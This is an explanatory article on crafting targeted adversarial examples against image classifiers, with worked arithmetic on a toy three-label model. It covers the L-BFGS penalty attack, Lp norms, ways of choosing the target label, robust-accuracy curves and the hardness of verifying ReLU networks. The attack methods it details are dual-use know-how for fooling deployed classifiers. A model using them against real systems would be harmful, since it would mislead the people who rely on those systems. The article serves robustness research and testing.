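# Targeted adversarial examples by optimisation: L-BFGS, fast gradient methods, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

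## Classifiers, input gradients and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) give a typical case in their notes for an MIT lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*: adding noise too faint for a person to see makes a network label a photograph of a pig as an airliner. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

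Finding the altered input is an optimisation problem. The best-known methods are L-BFGS (2013), the fast gradient sign method (2014), DeepFool (2015) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016). They differ in what they minimise and how many steps they take, but all use the slope of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers representing an image and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The input has one number per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A logit can be any real number, and the label with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. In a neural network, the function is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple nonlinear function to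 the result.

A made-up classifier with two pixels and three labels is enough to follow the arithmetic. Its logits are:

- A = 0
- B = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.2
- C = −12x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.6

For the image x = (0.4, 0.5) they come to 0, −1 and −3.9, so the label is A.

Softmax turns logits into numbers that behave like probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Here the three powers are 1, 0.368 and 0.020, which total 1.388, so the probabilities are 0.720 for A, 0.265 for B and 0.015 for C. Softmax keeps the labels in the same order, so it never changes the classifier's answer.

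Training also needs a measure of how wrong an output is, usually cross-entropy. For a single label, this is minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.328 for A, 1.328 for B and 4.228 for C. A label with probability 1 would have a cross-entropy of zero.

### The slope with respect to the input

Training programs use backpropagation to work out how to change the weights. It applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved a little. Suppose A is the correct label for the image above. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight 3 in B's formula is then B's probability times the first pixel, 0.265 × 0.4 = 0.106. The slope is positive, so training would make that weight slightly smaller.

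The chain rule can be used to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as well as the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this input gradient to change the pixels. For any label, the input gradient of the cross-entropy is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities, minus the gradient of that label's own logit. If the attacker wants label B, the gradient at (0.4, 0.5) is (−2.38, −2.87). Both entries are negative, so brightening either pixel lowers the loss for B. Moving the first pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 should lower the loss by about 0.024, and it does, from 1.328 to 1.304.

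Mądry and colleagues describe an attack as training with the roles of the data and weights swapped, so that the weights stay fixed while the data is optimised. This takes very little code. A short program on the University of Toronto course page *Adversarial Examples* gives the optimiser an array of noise to adjust instead of the network's weights, then makes up to 1,000 updates to lower the cross-entropy for a chosen label. The computation is also modest, because one forward pass through the network gives the loss and one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every pixel, however many there are.

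A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the point where it is computed. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and attacks differ largely in how they account for this.

### How large is a change?

The size of a change to an image is usually measured with an Lp norm. For a change v with entries v₁ to vₙ, this is (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that differ.

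The changes (0.12, 0.16) and (0, 0.25) to the two-pixel image each raise B's logit from −1 to 0, which equals A's logit.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.12, 0.16) | (0, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first change is smaller in L2 and L-infinity but larger in L0 and L1. A claim that one attack needs "less distortion" than another is therefore meaningless without a specified norm.

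The choice of norm also affects how the altered image looks. According to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, L2 and L-infinity attacks tend to spread a faint change over all the pixels, while L1 attacks alter a few pixels heavily and leave something like salt-and-pepper noise. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use three of the norms because earlier work did, and say that none is a perfect measure of how similar two images look to people.

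Most published measurements come from three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, including 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet contains about 14.2 million photographs according to *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), but classifiers usually train on a much smaller competition subset with 1,000 labels.

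### What the attacker can see

Computing an input gradient requires the model's weights and architecture. An attacker who has both has white-box access. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also includes knowledge of the training data in white-box access, though the gradient can be computed without it. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be the label alone or the label and the scores. Grey-box access is anything in between.

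White-box access is a strong assumption because outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial system, although anyone can get those of an open model. NIST explains that testers assume it anyway to cover the worst case. A model that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive one with less, but the reverse does not follow. Biggio and Roli add that the term "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance, since someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess roughly what the training images looked like.

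An attacker without access to the target's weights can train a substitute model, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and send those examples to the target. The attack works when the examples transfer, meaning that they fool the target as well as the substitute.

### Two discoveries in 2013

Biggio and Roli trace the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could beat a linear spam filter with a few well-chosen changes of wording. A linear filter gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message, so the attacker can start with the words that carry the largest weights.

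Nonlinear classifiers offer no such list, and some researchers thought this protected the classifiers from attack. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine, which scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples. Only 0.025% of their files got past it, and they supposed that the nonlinearity itself made the detector robust. Biggio and Roli think the files were caught because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

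The input gradient shows how a small change to each input feature would affect a classifier's score, and it can be recomputed as the input changes. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2013; online copy 2017) used it to build an attack. The attack starts from a malicious sample and follows the gradient to lower the classifier's "malicious" score, moving the sample back whenever it exceeds a set distance from the original. On MNIST, the attack made a linear support vector machine classify a 3 as a 7. The total change in grey level was limited to 5,000, about what it takes to turn twenty pixels from black to white, and the altered digit looked only faintly like a 7. Biggio and Roli later described this as an attack on a nonlinear learner, but the original paper specifies a linear one.

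The more serious test again used PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. An attacker who had to train a substitute classifier on 100 samples did only slightly worse.

Neural networks were much harder to evade, at least partly because the attack stalled. For a network with one hidden layer and an output score g between 0 and 1, the chain rule puts a factor g(1 − g) in front of every entry of the input gradient. When the network's score for "malicious" is close to 1, that factor is close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. The attack then had almost no gradient to follow and stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards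 known harmless files, which gave the search a direction again, and evasion rates rose.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label a network gave it. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see the background shift or the object change shape. Instead, for every sample and every network they tried, they got images that a person could hardly tell from the originals. Some of these were also misclassified by networks trained on different data. They named these images adversarial examples.

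Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, while Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the change and pushed the score as far as possible within it. They did so because, as they pointed out, an example that only just crosses the border is fragile, and the defender can catch it by moving the threshold a little. This difference in goals has lasted. Biggio and Roli regard minimal changes as a good way to study how sensitive a model is, and maximum-confidence examples as the better test of security.

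### Why people make them

The main reason is to measure robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, at a given budget, which is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. The standard public table is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks run together. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, the most robust of 98 listed models classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% when the attack can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

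Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because every adversarial example the attack finds is real, but a weak attack can miss others. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with mathematical proofs of robustness, which give a lower bound but are much harder to carry out. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, only for stronger attacks to break them.

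Adversarial examples can also be used to train a network. The program takes a batch of images, searches for the most damaging change to each within the budget, and updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. It then repeats this with the next batch, searching against the updated network. Mądry and colleagues argue that ordinary training unsurprisingly leaves models exposed, because it minimises average loss on typical data and its objective includes no adversary. Adversarial training adds one, but it reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found the robust models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

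Another reason to study adversarial examples is curiosity about the models themselves, which is what led Szegedy's group to them. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare adversarial examples to the optical illusions that psychologists use to study human vision. By then, researchers had proposed several explanations for why adversarial examples exist. One is that networks behave almost linearly around each input, so many tiny changes add up. Another is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can destroy. Wiyatno and colleagues considered the question still open.

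## Stating the problem: target label, distance and budget

Take an image x and a classifier f that assigns it a label. The attacker picks a different label t and looks for a change r, with one entry per pixel, that makes the classifier answer t. Szegedy and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation:

- minimise ‖r‖
- subject to f(x + r) = t
- and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

They measured r in L2, but other norms work too. The last line is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel of the altered image in its valid range. Several changes may tie for smallest, so we define the distance from x to label t as their common size. At that distance, the target's logit only ties with its rival's. The formulas below count a tie as success, but a real attack has to go slightly further.

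The untargeted problem replaces the second line with f(x + r) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. An image solves the untargeted problem exactly when it solves the targeted problem for some wrong label, so the untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances. Finding it this way means solving one targeted problem for each wrong label, or 999 problems when there are 1,000 labels, so people rarely do it. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running every targeted attack and keeping the closest result.

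Papers differ on what counts as a change of label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures the distance from whatever label the classifier currently gives, right or wrong. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the correct label, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. If the classifier is 80% accurate, a fifth of the distances averaged under the second convention are zero.

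### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, as in the three-class example. Let g be the gap between the current label's logit and the target's, and let w be the target's weights minus the current label's weights. A change r to the pixels reduces the gap by w·r, the sum of each pixel's change times its entry in w. The attacker needs the smallest r for which w·r reaches g.

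How much of the gap can a change of a given size close? The answer is the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·v| over all v with norm at most 1. A change of size ‖r‖ closes at most ‖r‖ times the dual norm, so ‖r‖ must be at least g divided by the dual norm. A change in the best direction closes exactly that much. The distance is therefore

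distance to t = (logit gap) / (dual norm of the weight difference)

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Best change |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute entry of w | only the pixel with the largest absolute entry |
| L2 | L2 norm of w | every pixel in proportion to its entry |
| L-infinity | sum of the absolute entries of w | every pixel by the same amount, up or down by the sign of its entry |

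Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the L2 case as a projection onto the boundary between two labels, and extend it to other norms with Hölder's inequality. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derive the same formula for defenders in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They prove that no smaller change can alter the label, and note that the bound is exact for linear classifiers.

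In the three-class example, x = (0.4, 0.5) is currently labelled A. A's weights are all zero, so w equals the target's weights. For target B, the gap is 1 and w = (3, 4), which has an L2 norm of 5 and an L1 norm of 7. For target C, the gap is 3.9 and w = (−12, 5), which has an L2 norm of 13 and an L1 norm of 17.

| Target | Norm | Distance | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | L2 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (0.52, 0.66) |
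| B | L-infinity | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (0.543, 0.643) |
| C | L2 | 3.9/13 = 0.3 | (0.123, 0.615) |
| C | L-infinity | 3.9/17 ≈ 0.229 | (0.171, 0.729) |

B is closer in both norms, so the untargeted distances are 0.2 in L2 and 0.143 in L∞. The change (0.12, 0.16), which the previous section used to compare norms, is the smallest change in L2 that changes the label.

The formula ignores the box and the third label, so both need checking. The box makes no difference here, because all four altered images have pixels between 0 and 1. The third label matters because the formula only brings the target level with the current label, and another label could be ahead of both by then. At the L2 endpoint for C, A and C tie at 0 while B's logit is −1.37, and the third label is also behind at the other three endpoints. If B had been ahead, C would have had to beat B as well, which adds another linear condition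 and usually requires a larger change. An untargeted attack doesn't need this check, because a third label in the lead is also a wrong label.

The linear problem remains easy when the box restricts the change. Hein and Andriushchenko solve it for L1, L2 and L-infinity in time proportional to d log d for d pixels. In L2, their solution is equivalent to moving along w until some pixel hits 0 or 1, holding that pixel there, and continuing with the rest until the gap closes. If every useful pixel reaches its limit first, no valid image closes the gap. Clipping a finished change back into the box is simpler, but it undoes some of the progress towards closing the gap, and the clipped image may no longer have the target label.

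### A fixed budget, and the curve that joins the two forms

A tester can also set the budget ε in advance and look for the most damaging image within it. The targeted version is:

- maximise the margin of t, its logit minus the largest other logit
- subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε
- and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The attack succeeds if the margin is positive. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, write the untargeted version as maximising a loss over the set of allowed images. Testers want to maximise a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. Because that loss is flat almost everywhere, it has no useful gradient, so attacks maximise a smoother substitute such as the cross-entropy or the margin.

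With an L2 budget of 0.25 in the three-class example, the best change towards B raises its logit by 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, giving a margin of 0.25. The best change towards C raises its logit by 3.25, but the margin is still −0.65. The attack can therefore achieve target B but not C, consistent with their distances of 0.2 and 0.3. In general, a perfect fixed-budget attack succeeds exactly when the budget is at least the distance. Someone who has only a fixed-budget attack can therefore estimate the distance by running it at several budgets, repeatedly halving the interval between the largest budget that fails and the smallest that succeeds.

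Over a whole test set, robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose untargeted distance is greater than ε. Plotting it against ε gives what Scionis and colleagues call the robustness-perturbation curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises as ε increases. A minimum-distance attack produces one distance per image, which is enough to plot the entire curve, while a fixed-budget attack produces only one point on the curve per run.

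Most published comparisons report accuracy at a single budget. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, and for ImageNet they are 3.0 and 4/255. A model that leads at one budget may trail at another, because the curves of accuracy against budget can cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at varying budgets. In L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and in L-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Ranks exaggerate these changes somewhat, since models with nearly equal accuracy swap places easily. Still, the tester chooses the budget, and results at a single budget don't show how much the comparison depends on that choice.

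### Choosing the target

A targeted measurement also needs a rule for picking t. Carlini and Wagner use three: a wrong label drawn at random, the easiest wrong label, and the hardest. To find the easiest and hardest they attack every wrong label and compare the distances, except on ImageNet, where they save time by trying 100 random labels. These are the average L2 distances for their own attack, which succeeded on every image:

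| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target is about twice as far away as the easiest on MNIST, three times on CIFAR-10 and seven times on ImageNet, where the table labels the easiest and hardest cases "untargeted" and "least likely". An average targeted distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen. Images that the classifier already gets wrong also lower the CIFAR-10 average for the easiest target. That classifier was 80% accurate, so roughly a fifth of the distances should be zero, and the average over the rest would be nearer 0.21.

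Attacking every label takes a lot of computation, so testers often choose targets by their logits, which take only one forward pass to compute. They use the least likely label, the one with the lowest logit, as a proxy for the hardest target, and the wrong labels with the highest logits as proxies for the easiest. Both proxies are based only on the logit gap and leave out the dual norm that divides it. In the three-class example, C's gap is 3.9 times B's, but its L2 distance is only 1.5 times B's, because C's logit responds much more strongly to the pixels.

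Changing the constant in C's formula from −1.6 to −0.2 makes the shortcut fail. C's logit at x becomes −2.5, so B, at −1, is still the runner-up. But C is now nearer in L2 distance, at 2.5/13 = 0.192 compared with 0.2 for B. B is still nearer in L-infinity distance, at 0.143 compared with 2.5/17 = 0.147 for C, so the nearest label can depend on the norm.

Real networks fail in the same way. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench, try only the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, out of 999 on ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which chooses its targets based on an analysis of linear models, gives two ImageNet images for which AutoAttack found no adversarial example, but attacks targeting labels ranked 18th and 52nd by logit succeeded. These two images show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

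*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual ways of choosing targets, at random or by predicted probability, are hard to interpret. It proposes using language models to score how close two labels are in meaning, then taking the closest label as the easiest target and the most distant as the hardest. One advantage is that the targets stay the same for every model, whereas under a runner-up rule they depend on the model. The drawback is that closeness in meaning does not depend on the classifier, so the label closest in meaning may not be the one that takes the smallest change in pixels to reach.

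### When any error counts

When the target is the attacker's goal, only label t counts as success. Someone who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit sign gains nothing if the classifier calls it a tree. A tester measuring robust accuracy counts any wrong label against the model, but may still aim at particular labels to steer the search. Scionis and colleagues, for instance, aim some of their runs at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels and accept any wrong label that results.

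Choosing a target can help even when any error would do. In the altered example, C is at distance 0.192 and B at 0.2. With an L2 budget of 0.195, an untargeted attack that climbs the highest wrong logit starts with B, raises its logit to −0.025 and gets stuck, since any small move within the budget lowers it again. The image is still classified correctly. An attack aimed at C raises C's logit to +0.035 and succeeds. The untargeted attack fails because the highest wrong logit has two separate peaks within the budget and the attack climbs the lower one, whereas each logit taken alone has only one peak.

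Gowal and colleagues used this observation to build MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong label in turn and keeps any error it finds. They prove that if the classifier is linear and the set of allowed images is convex, one run per wrong label always finds the best attack. They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three labels and compared MultiTargeted with an ordinary attack run from two random starting points. On inputs where an error was possible, MultiTargeted always found one, while the ordinary attack did so 96.16% of the time. The ordinary attack's rate fell to 92.39% where only one of the two wrong labels was reachable, which is a problem because good classifiers have few reachable wrong labels.

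The gains on real networks were smaller and less uniform. With equal computation on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for a well-tuned ordinary attack. On an MNIST model, the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST model being far from linear around each image, which makes extra starting points more useful than extra targets.

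On ImageNet, the choice of target label changed how two networks compared. Earlier work had found that a network with added denoising blocks withstood random-target attacks better than a standard one, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues point out that these results need not conflict, because resisting a random label and resisting every label are different tasks. One therefore cannot infer robust accuracy from a success rate against random targets.

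### Why deep networks have no such formula

For a linear classifier, the images with label t form a convex region: any image on the straight line between two of them also has label t. If no small move within this region gets closer to the original image x, the search has found the closest image with label t. In a deep network, the region can bend or break into separate pieces. The constraint f(x + r) = t is non-convex, and a search may stop in one piece when another is closer to x.

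The difficulty is easiest to see in networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear. Standard methods can then find the closest image that fits that pattern, but n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns to check.

There is probably no way around this that works for every network. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017), it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that meets one set of linear conditions leads to an output that meets another. Whether an image within a given L-infinity budget gets label t is a question of this kind. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each listing three true-or-false statements, and asks whether some assignment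 makes at least one statement true in every clause. The network takes 1 for true and 0 for false, and for each clause it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for a clause is 1 if any of its three statements is true and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses add up to n only when the assignment makes every clause true. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

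Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof. It did not properly handle inputs close to 0 or 1 but not equal to them. To show that the problem is in NP, it also relied on guessing a suitable input, without showing that such an input has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts, the second by guessing which units are on and solving the remaining linear problem. They also proved that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not depend on depth. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, and exact solvers do finish on some small networks.

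For anything larger, testers rely on attacks, which give only upper bounds on the minimum adversarial distance and on robust accuracy. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image tightens these bounds.

Hein and Andriushchenko derive a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example by adapting the linear formula. They divide the logit gap by the largest gradient difference anywhere in a ball around the image, instead of by a linear classifier's fixed weight difference. No adversarial example can be closer than the result, provided the result is no larger than the ball's radius. They work out the bound for networks with one hidden layer and warn that the computation grows rapidly with each added layer.

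## The penalty method with L-BFGS

The condition f(x + r) = t gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss that falls smoothly as the target becomes more likely. For a fixed positive number c, their attack solves this problem:

- minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, t)
- subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

Any continuous loss will do, but cross-entropy is the usual choice. Replacing a hard constraint with a term that penalises violations is called a penalty method. The trade-off constant c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. Solving the new problem does not guarantee the label t, so the attacker has to check the label and try again with another c. The attack therefore nests an inner search for the best image at a given c, which uses the L-BFGS optimiser, within an outer search for the best c.

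### What c does

Suppose the target in the three-class example is B, and leave label C out for now. The shortest route to B runs in the direction (0.6, 0.8). After a distance d along it, B's logit is −1 + 5d while A's stays at 0, so the objective is

c·d + ln(1 + e^(1 − 5d))

A small extra distance raises the first term at a rate of c and lowers the second at a rate of 5(1 − p), where p is B's current probability. The minimum is where the two rates balance, at p = 1 − c/5. Choosing c therefore amounts to choosing how confident the classifier ends up, and the distance follows:

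d = (1 + ln((5 − c)/c)) / 5

| c | B's final probability | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.477 | B |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.200 | tie |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.119 | A |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0 | A |

At c = 4 the image doesn't move, because even a small first step increases the distance penalty by more than it reduces the classification loss. This happens whenever c is above about 3.66.

### Which way to search

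In the table, the closest successful image comes from the largest c that still succeeds, just under 2.5. Yet Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c. Taken literally, that would be a bad search, because every c below 2.5 succeeds in the example and a smaller c moves the image further.

The wording would be right if the constant multiplied the loss. Dividing the objective by c gives |r| + K·loss, where K = 1/c, so the smallest successful K corresponds to the largest successful c. Tabacof and Valle (2015) put their constant on the loss and correctly look for the lowest value that works. Wiyatno and colleagues leave c on the distance but tell the reader to keep raising it until the attack succeeds. A search that starts from a small c then succeeds on the first attempt with a larger change than necessary, while one that starts from too large a c moves further from the values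 that work.

The values of c also depend on whether the distance is squared. Carlini and Wagner restate the attack with the squared L2 distance, which moves the threshold in the example from 2.5 to 6.25. Squaring also helps the optimiser, because the plain norm has no gradient at r = 0, where a search naturally starts. A value of c copied from someone else's code is hard to interpret without knowing which term it multiplies and whether the distance is squared.

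### Building a step from past gradients

The gradient shows which way is downhill but not how far to go. Newton's method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes, to work out the distance. For n input values, the Hessian has n² entries. OverFeat, an ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, takes 146,523 input values, so its Hessian would have more than 21 billion entries.

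Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from gradients they have computed anyway. After each move they record a pair of vectors: s, the change in position, and y, the change in the gradient. If the gradient changed a lot over a short move, the function curves sharply in that direction and the next step should be short. The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, combines all the pairs into an n-by-n matrix. L-BFGS, the "limited-memory" version, keeps only the most recent pairs and never writes the matrix out. *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026), a tutorial on large optimisation problems, gives the usual recipe for the direction:

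1. Set q equal to the current gradient.
2. Go through the stored pairs from newest to oldest. For each pair, compute α = (s·q)/(y·s) and subtract αy from q.
3. Multiply q by (s·y)/(y·y), using the newest pair, and call the result z.
4. Go through the pairs again from oldest to newest. For each pair, compute β = (y·z)/(y·s) and add (α − β)s to z.
5. Move in the direction −z.

Memory and computation are both proportional to the number of pixels times the number of pairs. With 15 pairs, an attack on OverFeat stores about 4.4 million numbers.

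With one variable, the recipe reduces to drawing a straight line through the last two gradients and moving to where it crosses zero. In the example above with c = 1, the answer is 0.477 and the gradient of the objective at distance 0 is −2.655. Suppose the first move goes to 0.2, where the gradient is −1.5. The gradient rose by 1.155 over a distance of 0.2, so at that rate it should reach zero after another 1.5 × 0.2/1.155 = 0.260. The next three positions are 0.460, 0.473 and 0.477.

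The curvature estimate can be poor, so L-BFGS checks each step with a line search. *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* (Liu and Nocedal, 1989) used a search based on the two Wolfe conditions. The first requires the function to fall by at least a set fraction of what the initial slope predicts. The second requires the slope along the direction to have flattened enough, which guarantees that y·s is positive and keeps the next direction pointing downhill. The search tries the full step first and accepts it if it meets both conditions. Each further try requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

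In Liu and Nocedal's experiments, storing more pairs usually reduced the number of function evaluations, though the gain levelled off. They also proved that L-BFGS converges from any starting point on uniformly convex problems, but attacks on deep networks aren't in that class.

### Keeping the pixels in range

Plain L-BFGS knows nothing about the box. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, adapted it to variables with upper and lower limits, and this bounded version, L-BFGS-B, is what the attack uses. One iteration goes as follows:

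1. Build a quadratic model of the objective from the current gradient and the stored pairs.
2. Start from the current image and go straight down the gradient. When a pixel reaches 0 or 1, hold it there and let the others continue. Stop at the first point where the model no longer falls.
3. Keep the held pixels fixed and minimise the model over the rest, cutting the move short if it would leave the box.
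4. Search along the line from the current image to the resulting point until the true objective has fallen enough.
5. Compute the new gradient and store the new pair, unless y·s is too close to zero or negative.

The last check is necessary because the line search in this version only shortens steps, and so cannot guarantee a positive y·s.

The box constraint affects the example once c drops below about 0.53. At c = 0.5 the unconstrained minimum is (0.784, 1.012), so the second pixel exceeds its upper limit of 1. Clipping would give (0.784, 1). L-BFGS-B instead holds the second pixel at 1 and adjusts the first to compensate, which gives (0.790, 1).

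### The search over c

Tabacof and Valle describe the outer search in full. They start with a very small K, the constant that multiplies the loss, and double it until the attack succeeds. They then bisect between zero and the successful value, keeping a lower end that fails and an upper end that succeeds, until the interval is narrow enough. Each trial is a complete run of L-BFGS-B with 15 stored pairs and at most 150 iterations. To save time, they start each bisection run from the best change found so far.

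The threshold in the example is K = 0.4. Starting from 0.01, the doubling phase fails at 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 and succeeds at 0.64. Bisecting down to an interval narrower than 0.01 takes seven more runs and ends at K = 0.405 (treating the exact tie at 0.4 as a failure), with a distance of 0.205. That makes 13 optimisations for one image and one target. If each used all 150 iterations and every line search accepted its first try, they would take about 3,900 forward and backward passes in total. Warm starts should reduce this considerably, but DeepFool and the fast gradient methods still need far fewer passes.

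### The 2013 measurements

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as

√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n)

where x′ is the altered image, n is the number of pixel values and the pixels run from 0 to 1. This is the L2 distance divided by √n, or roughly the typical change per pixel. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, multiplying by 28 turns it back into an L2 distance. The table shows the average distortion that took each model's accuracy on the training images to zero.

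| MNIST model | Ordinary test error | Average distortion | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

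Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. Among the linear models, those trained with more weight decay had larger adversarial distortions and also made more ordinary errors. Smaller weights alone can't explain the larger distortions, because halving every weight and bias halves both the logit gap and the dual norm, which leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged. Strong weight decay must also have changed the weights relative to one another.

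For ImageNet, the attack made AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, label a randomly chosen set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, or about 1.7 steps out of 255 in each colour value. Because AlexNet's input has about 150,000 values, this corresponds to an L2 distance of about 2.5, well inside the MNIST range, even though the average distortion is far smaller than any in the MNIST table. The change was hard to see because it was spread over so many values.

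Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them barely readable, and accuracy was 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused error rates of only 5.0% and 4.3% on the two networks with two hidden layers.

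The linear formula accounts for a gap of this size. An adversarial change lies entirely along the weight difference w, while random noise lies mostly in directions that don't affect the logit gap. For the same distortion on n pixels, the adversarial change moves the logit gap √n times as far as noise typically does, which is 28 times as far on MNIST.

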